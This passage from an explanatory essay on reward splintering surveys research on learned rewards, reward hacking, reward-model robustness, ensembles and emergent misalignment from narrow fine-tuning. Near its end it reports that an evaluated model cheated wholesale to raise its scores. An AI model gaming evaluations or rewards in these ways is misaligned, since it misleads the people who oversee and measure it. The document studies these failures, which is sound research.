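Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains one classifier in the ordinary way. It then trains a second to fit the same labels while giving different answers on the unlabelled data. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "yes", the penalty for agreeing about an object is

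−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they disagree if each answers independently.

The two penalties have different effects in the factory. Suppose the first classifier has learned "count red", and the unlabelled objects are red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs in equal numbers. Suppose also that every classifier gives its preferred answer a probability of 90%. The second classifier could then learn any of these rules, all of which fit the training labels:

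| Second rule | How often it agrees with "count red" on new objects | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | Always | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| Count cubes | Half the time | 0 | 0.96 |
| Count bled (red in training, blue afterwards) | Never | 0.22 | 0.20 |

DivDis correctly prefers "count cubes". It penalises the bled rule as heavily as a copy of "count red", because the bled rule always gives the opposite answer to "count red", so you can work out either answer from the other. D-BAT prefers the bled rule, and will learn something else only if that rule is hard for the network to represent. But if the new objects are all red eggs and blue cubes, "count cubes" always disagrees with "count red". D-BAT then gives "count cubes" the lowest possible penalty, while DivDis penalises it as heavily as a copy.

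In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved this kind of result for a toy problem and confirmed it on pictures that each joined a digit and a vehicle. DivDis worked best when half of the unlabelled pictures broke the training pattern, and D-BAT worked best when all of them did. With other mixtures, a method's accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. So these methods need roughly the right proportion of examples that break the training pattern, which someone entering a new environment can't usually arrange.

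### When the pattern has exceptions

Researchers made Waterbirds, a well-known set of bird pictures, by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most of the birds are on the matching background, but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 5%, break this misleading pattern. These exceptions give a classifier evidence that the label depends on the bird, much as the 2% of coins placed at random did in CoinRun.

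Several methods exploit the exceptions. One, JTT, gives extra weight to pictures that a first classifier gets wrong. It scores 86.7% on its worst combination of bird and background if engineers can tune it using background labels. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the exceptions from the training set, JTT's worst score fell to 26.5%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 82.4% for DivDis. DivDis had the help of unlabelled pictures that did include exceptions, and labels for 16 of them.

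These gains are large, but they partly depend on the clean design of the test. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on detecting collapsed lungs in real chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain as treatment, so a classifier can learn to look for drains instead. A useful classifier should rank untreated patients above healthy people. Ordinary training did this for 71.7% of pairs and DivDis for 73.7%.

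The results also depend on the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and earlier training with the second best could lower accuracy by 20 points on standard image tests. They could also choose the unlabelled data so that one type of network succeeded and another did no better than guessing, or the reverse. Forcing classifiers to disagree pushes them toward a different rule, but the network's biases still influence which rule they learn.

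### Who decides that there are two candidates

ACE produced two rewards for CoinRun, and HappyFaces requires two classifiers. Armstrong told AXRP that the number two "is a human judgment of what features are important". His example was pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both are always 0 or both are always 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of either 0 would distinguish the classes just as well, as would hundreds of other fragments.

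Armstrong thinks that the new data can narrow down the possible splits. If the AI sees many pictures with a 0 above a 1, the useful split is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should split them differently. This is a good answer for features that the AI has already seen appear separately, but it doesn't help with those that will only do so later. By then, the AI may have acted on one of them.

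Finding more than two rules has also proved difficult. Lee and colleagues joined four pictures into one, so that four features always agreed in training, and gave DivDis either two heads or four. They then tested whether any head had learned each feature, with 50% as the score for guessing:

| Feature | Two heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| House numbers | 66.5% | 75.1% |
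| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Photos of objects | 51.5% | 53.4% |

Four heads did better than two, but they barely learned the hardest feature. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two classifiers in their own tests. If the feature people care about is the hardest to learn, as it was with the vehicles, the correct rule may be missing from the list, and then a person's answers can't select it.

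The one-bit question has a related weakness. A person can choose between two CoinRun pictures because winning and losing look different, but someone who picks the picture of an agent touching a coin can't see which property of the picture earned the high score. When Aligned AI claimed that ACE could also separate smiles from coloured bars under the faces, a reader asked how anyone would know that those were the two rules being compared. Researchers can check this in a game by watching thousands of further levels. It would be much harder to draw one picture of honour as a good reputation and another of honour as keeping one's word, and harder still to check what an AI had learned from the answer.

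### Would a capable AI run these tests unprompted?

Another reader of the CoinRun announcement thought the problem might solve itself. To do science, an AI has to notice when its evidence fits two hypotheses and find an experiment that separates them. An AI that could do this would notice the first time the coin was in an odd place, give roughly equal weight to "get the coin" and "go right", and then try each or ask someone. On this view, an AI that couldn't do this would also be too weak at science to improve itself, and so much less dangerous, unless it was extremely persuasive or people let it control weapons.

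A capable AI would probably notice the ambiguity sooner than ACE, and might not need 50 levels. But in these tests it couldn't learn which goal was intended by trying each one, because the new levels give no reward whichever goal it pursues. It would have to ask, or infer what its designers meant from what it knows about people. Language models, which learn human concepts from text, may be better able to infer this than an agent that has seen only a platform game.

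The reader also assumes that the AI treats its goal as a guess about what people want, but Langosco and colleagues' agent was not built to do that. Training had given it a habit of going right, and better reasoning could just help it get there faster. They compare this with human evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. Understanding this has not made biologists want as many children as possible.

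## Evidence from learned reward models and language models

Researchers who build reward models for robots and chatbots rarely mention refactoring, so most of their experiments test it only indirectly. Some experiments measure what a learned reward does in unfamiliar situations, where the refactoring equation sets no score. Others reword the description of a familiar situation and test whether its score stays the same, as the equation requires.

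### Robots with accurate reward models

A robot can fail badly even if its reward model predicts preferences almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot arms, which had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch. A program, rather than people, compared pairs of attempts using the true reward. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and a robot then trained on its scores.

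| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face. Let x be its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative behind it. The intended reward falls with distance from the mouth, like −|x|, but the reward model learned something closer to −x. The two are equal in front of the face, but ten centimetres behind the mouth −|x| is −10 and −x is +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In Armstrong's terms, these are two natural refactorings of the same scores, and the wrong one is slightly simpler.

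The robot was optimising properly. Its behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward, while a robot trained on the true reward scored only 124.

In an experiment by Tien and colleagues, a robot trained with a learned reward model to reach a target instead folded its arm and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The robot did better as the researchers removed more of these irrelevant inputs, although the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only slightly. Each irrelevant input that happens to accompany success adds another rule that fits the data.

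A learned reward can also fail when the task stays the same and only the learner is new. Usually, an agent and its reward model train together, and the reward model learns from comparisons between the agent's attempts. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the reward model after this training and used it to train a second agent from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the first agent's practice from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The first agent performed better when it practised more, but the second agent performed worse.

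McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-practised agent produces mostly good attempts, so the comparisons contain little information about bad ones. A new agent starts out making mostly bad attempts, and the reward model is a poor guide to which of them are better. Refactoring assumes that the starting reward is right about every old environment. Here it may have been right only about the environments the first agent visited, which is a problem even before anyone adds a new feature.

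This failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new agents trained on its repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose agent got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward.

### The same answer in different words

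Reward models for chatbots score written answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited a standard test of these models in 28 ways that should not change which of two answers is better. For example, they paraphrased the text, added typos and put quotation marks around the answers. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing on some edits.

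By accident, the correct answer to every maths question in the original test was inside a box, and the wrong one came after the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. A model that relied only on the format would have scored 0% after the swap, so this model's judgments must have depended partly on the mathematics. But it had also learned to reward the box, much as an AI in the factory might learn to reward red.

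This comes close to a direct test of refactoring. Wu and colleagues require a reward model to give an edited answer about the same score as the original:

R(edited answer) ≈ R(original answer)

This is the approximate refactoring equation, with the edited answer as the new environment and the original as its old counterpart. By the invariance argument, a reward that scores the originals correctly has a successor that satisfies the equation. But a trained network applies its own formula to the edited text, and that formula may depend on the box.

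Engineers can train a network to satisfy the equation more closely. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for giving paraphrases different scores. On ordinary chat questions, this cut the accuracy lost to edits from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9, and it helped with kinds of edits the network had not seen in training. However, accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

Reward models that judge videos of robots have a similar weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that many general-purpose models judge the same video differently when someone rewords the task. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent, and size alone was not enough to make a model consistent. The paper also found that a model can be accurate on average and still give contradictory judgments.

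Other tests vary what the user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, collected 1,097 tasks, each with four answers in different styles. For each answer, they wrote a request that only that answer suits. For example, one request asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score for choosing the right answer out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

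Zhou and Li think the usual tests miss this problem because those tests are built on the assumption that everyone prefers the same answer. If the training data were built on the same assumption, its labels would fit both "a good answer" and "a good answer for this person". However, the low scores may exaggerate the problem. Language models wrote both the answers and the requests, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the intended choices may be debatable.

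### Whether several reward models notice the error

A cautious AI needs to detect when its candidate rewards disagree. Engineers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare or average their scores.

McKinney and colleagues found a case where averaging reward networks works. Their agent lived in two connected rooms and earned reward for staying in the inner one. It rarely went outside, so the data included little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new agents trained on that network did better than the first agent, but almost as many earned nearly no reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The networks mostly gave mistaken high scores to different places, so averaging reduced those scores.

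*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It proves that averaging reward models can reduce reward hacking when the models are samples from some distribution, such as models from separate training runs. But averaging removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its models share. Suppose five models each give an answer 8 points. The answer might deserve 8, or it might deserve 5 and every model overrates it by 3. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same either way, so we need outside evidence to distinguish the two cases, such as a program that checks the answer.

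They also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If J models make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is J when the J judges are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine language models used as judges, making them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

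Ensembles still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each maths problem and used five reward models to choose one. On average, the five together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than one alone. But they chose a correct solution for only 10% of the test problems, even though about 37% had at least one among the 32.

Longer optimisation can undo early gains. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to write maths solutions that four models, including itself, would judge correct. Its accuracy rose at first. With further training, the four models judged its solutions more and more favourably on average, but the solutions became less accurate.

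An ensemble is therefore a poor substitute for a list of refactorings unless its members learn different rules. Five networks trained on the same rubes and bleggs may all learn "count red", and they would then all make the same confident prediction about blue cubes.

### Borrowing human concepts

These failures may matter less if an AI already has the right concepts. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text that shows how people use words like "art supplies" and "fragile", so it may be able to state the right refactoring briefly, while "count the bled objects" would need a long, strange description in its vocabulary. This is a good answer to Goodman's problem with grue.

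Engineers need a model that has the concepts and a way to make the reward use them. The reward models that favoured a boxed answer did so even though they were also built from language models.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this by putting a language model between the robot and its reward. Suppose someone packing art supplies shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, and the robot later encounters modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. Given the person's purpose, the robot should match the clay to the paintbrush. But a program that compares pictures will match the scrubber, and one that compares names will match the toothbrush.

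GIFT first shows GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what the person preferred and what the robot would have done by default. GPT-4o suggests what the person was trying to achieve. Given that intent, it then matches each new object to a familiar one or marks it as irrelevant. The robot scores the new situation s′ by

R̃(s′) = R(f(s′))

where f replaces the new objects with their familiar matches and R is the reward learned in training. This has the same form as R∗ = R∘q. Armstrong's q covers only environments that have an old counterpart, but f supplies a counterpart for new objects as well. Every new situation then gets a definite score, and whether the score is right depends on f.

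The four simulated tasks were to move a mug while keeping liquids away from electronics, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack and store objects in a drawer. The last two had two versions each, such as packing art supplies or reading material. Across the tasks, the robots encountered more than 50 objects they hadn't trained with.

Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with matching by pictures, by descriptions and by GPT-4o without an inferred intent. They measured how often each method predicted which of two movements the person would prefer, using 250 pairs per scene and three random seeds. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. On a real robot arm, it correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone among the valuables.

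The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative. Both methods had the same general knowledge, but GPT-4o often labeled relevant objects irrelevant when it had no information about the person's goal. Picking out the relevant concept still required demonstrations.

GIFT is the best evidence here that borrowed concepts can help a learned reward generalise to new objects, but its tasks suit the method well. Amin and colleagues chose intents that have short English names, and the simulated people followed a reward function the researchers wrote. GPT-4o also received the name of each object, so it didn't have to recognise the clay. The researchers instructed it to describe categories and avoid mentioning particular objects, which ruled out "pack the paintbrush" even though that also fits the demonstrations.

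One paintbrush could also mean "set aside painting supplies", in which case watercolours belong in the bag and clay does not. GIFT prompts GPT-4o for three possible motivations, ranked by likelihood. Engineers could use these to detect splintering: the robot would ask a person whenever the three motivations imply different answers about an object. But GIFT does not yet measure its confidence or abstain when its confidence is low. Amin and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also that GPT-4o's descriptions vary in how general they are.

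Amin and colleagues also give an error bound. If K is the similarity between a new state and its match, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward changes by at most L(1 − K) between them, the total error is at most

L · Σ(1 − K)

added up over every step of the movement. However, "error" here means the difference between GIFT's score and the score that the learned reward would have given the new state directly. Amin and colleagues introduced GIFT because that direct score can be arbitrary. The bound therefore doesn't tell us how far GIFT's score is from what the person wants.

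### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models don't always generalize from training as intended, even when the training involves concepts they know. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

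The insecure code has at least two possible explanations. Someone who writes it for an unsuspecting user may be malicious, and a malicious person would also give harmful answers on other topics, but someone who writes it for a security course is being helpful. The framing of the request changes which explanation is plausible, even though the code is almost the same.

Bad medical advice is ambiguous in another way:

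| What the model might learn | Medical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Give bad advice about medicine | Bad advice | Normal answers |
| Give bad advice about everything | Bad advice | Bad advice |

All the training questions are medical, so both rules fit them perfectly. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, reports that a model can learn the first rule. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas, which supplied information the medical examples lacked, and the model then gave bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

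Without such help, models tend to learn the broader rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broad effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data as well while behaving better in general.

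A model's performance on its training task may not show which rule it has learned. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model in a setting with malicious responses. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was 99.87% accurate on the task and gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. With a method that limited how far the model drifted in one internal direction, it was 99.88% accurate and gave misaligned answers 6.45% of the time, though that rate varied a lot between runs. A more general penalty on changing the model could lower the rate to 3.57%, but accuracy fell to 87.55%.

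These results partly support the language-model reply, because the broader rule is a recognisable human idea, closer to "be malicious" than to "count the bled objects". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a related pattern of activity in the model before any fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The model seems to have used a concept it already had. But many of its concepts fitted the examples, and training selected one that the examples didn't require.

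How often this happens is less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while preserving over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to superficial details. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad examples. With the lengths matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

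The measured rate also shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. Some attribute it to a malicious persona, others to the intent implied by the training data or to the training process itself. The effect matters for refactoring even if it occurs only sometimes, because it shows that a model can have the intended concept and still learn a different one. But most of this research involves training models to imitate examples, with no explicit reward function to carry over.

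### Knowing which concept applies

In 2026 Armstrong argued that language models are good at reasoning about concepts but bad at choosing which ones apply. He thinks that when people meet a new situation, they notice that it doesn't fit, work out which concepts matter and then weigh them. A language model can do the last step well, for example by comparing several moral theories and explaining what each implies. But its conclusion is only as good as the description it starts from, and a description can make slavery sound like a loving relationship by leaving out the central facts.

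His example comes from a story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped. Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. We side with Diogenes because we can see that it's a chicken. If someone had told us only that he was holding a small, pale man by the neck and calling him too stupid to be human, we would probably have defended the man.

Armstrong tried this on Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this individual is not a real human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the individual was human. It recognised the similarity to the story about Plato and suggested that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that the individual might be one.

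This is one informal test with one prompt, and Armstrong didn't report giving the prompt to any people. He admits that the wording is misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, but says this is the point, because an AI will encounter misleading descriptions. Many human readers would probably also assume that the "fellow" is a person. This mistake is also fairly safe, since treating a chicken as a person does less harm than treating a small, pale person as a chicken.

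One commenter objected that the test gives the model less information than a person would have, since someone watching Diogenes sees the bird, while the model gets a few words. The commenter estimated that a phrase of five tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads) carries only about 83 bits. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case. He expects such systems to fail in other new situations, and cited as evidence that self-driving cars still need human oversight. He also conceded that both sides can treat the evidence as confirming their view, because optimists see steady improvement where he sees engineers patching one gap after another.

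Another commenter suggested household robots as a better test, because homes vary so much that engineers can't easily train a robot on all of them. This commenter thought language models generalise less well than people, but that many critics exaggerate the difference.

GIFT shows that a language model can choose a relevant concept if it has demonstrations. But the model received correct names for all the objects, so it did not have to handle a description that called a chicken a fellow. Such a description leaves out the feature that matters. No rule stated in terms of "small", "pale" and "stupid" can recover that feature, so the AI has to look again or ask.

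Armstrong's other argument, which doesn't depend on the chicken, is that an AI may work out how people would extend a value and still pursue something else. It can test its factual concepts against the world and drop "human" if another concept predicts better, but it has no such test for which values to keep. Armstrong therefore wants engineers to build the ability to extend values into an AI's goals from the start, rather than hope that a capable AI will adopt the right extension. GIFT does something like this on a small scale, since it uses GPT-4o's judgment in calculating the reward. Armstrong has not shared all the details of his own plan.

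### When a model cheats

The commenter who raised the question of information also mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, reported on the model in June 2026 but did not consider its own figures robust. The commenter said METR had failed to evaluate the model because of "wholesale cheating". By this account, the model pursued a high score at the expense of the task the score was meant to measure.

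It is tempting to treat this as reward splintering, with "solve the task" and "get the score" as the two refactorings. But the same behaviour could have several causes:

| What might have happened in training | What the cheating would mean |
|---|---|
| Cheating never worked | The model extended "get the score" to a new situation |
| Cheating sometimes worked and earned reward | The model repeated what its training had rewarded |
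| The model learned to do the task, but misread the rules of the evaluation | The model misunderstood what was allowed |

Only the first would be a clear case of splintering. In the second, the training scores were already wrong, and a perfect refactoring would preserve the mistake. To tell the two apart, we would need to know which training tasks allowed cheating and how cheating was scored. Langosco and colleagues could draw conclusions about their CoinRun agent because they had chosen where to put the coin in every training level, whereas METR's observation comes from the evaluation alone.
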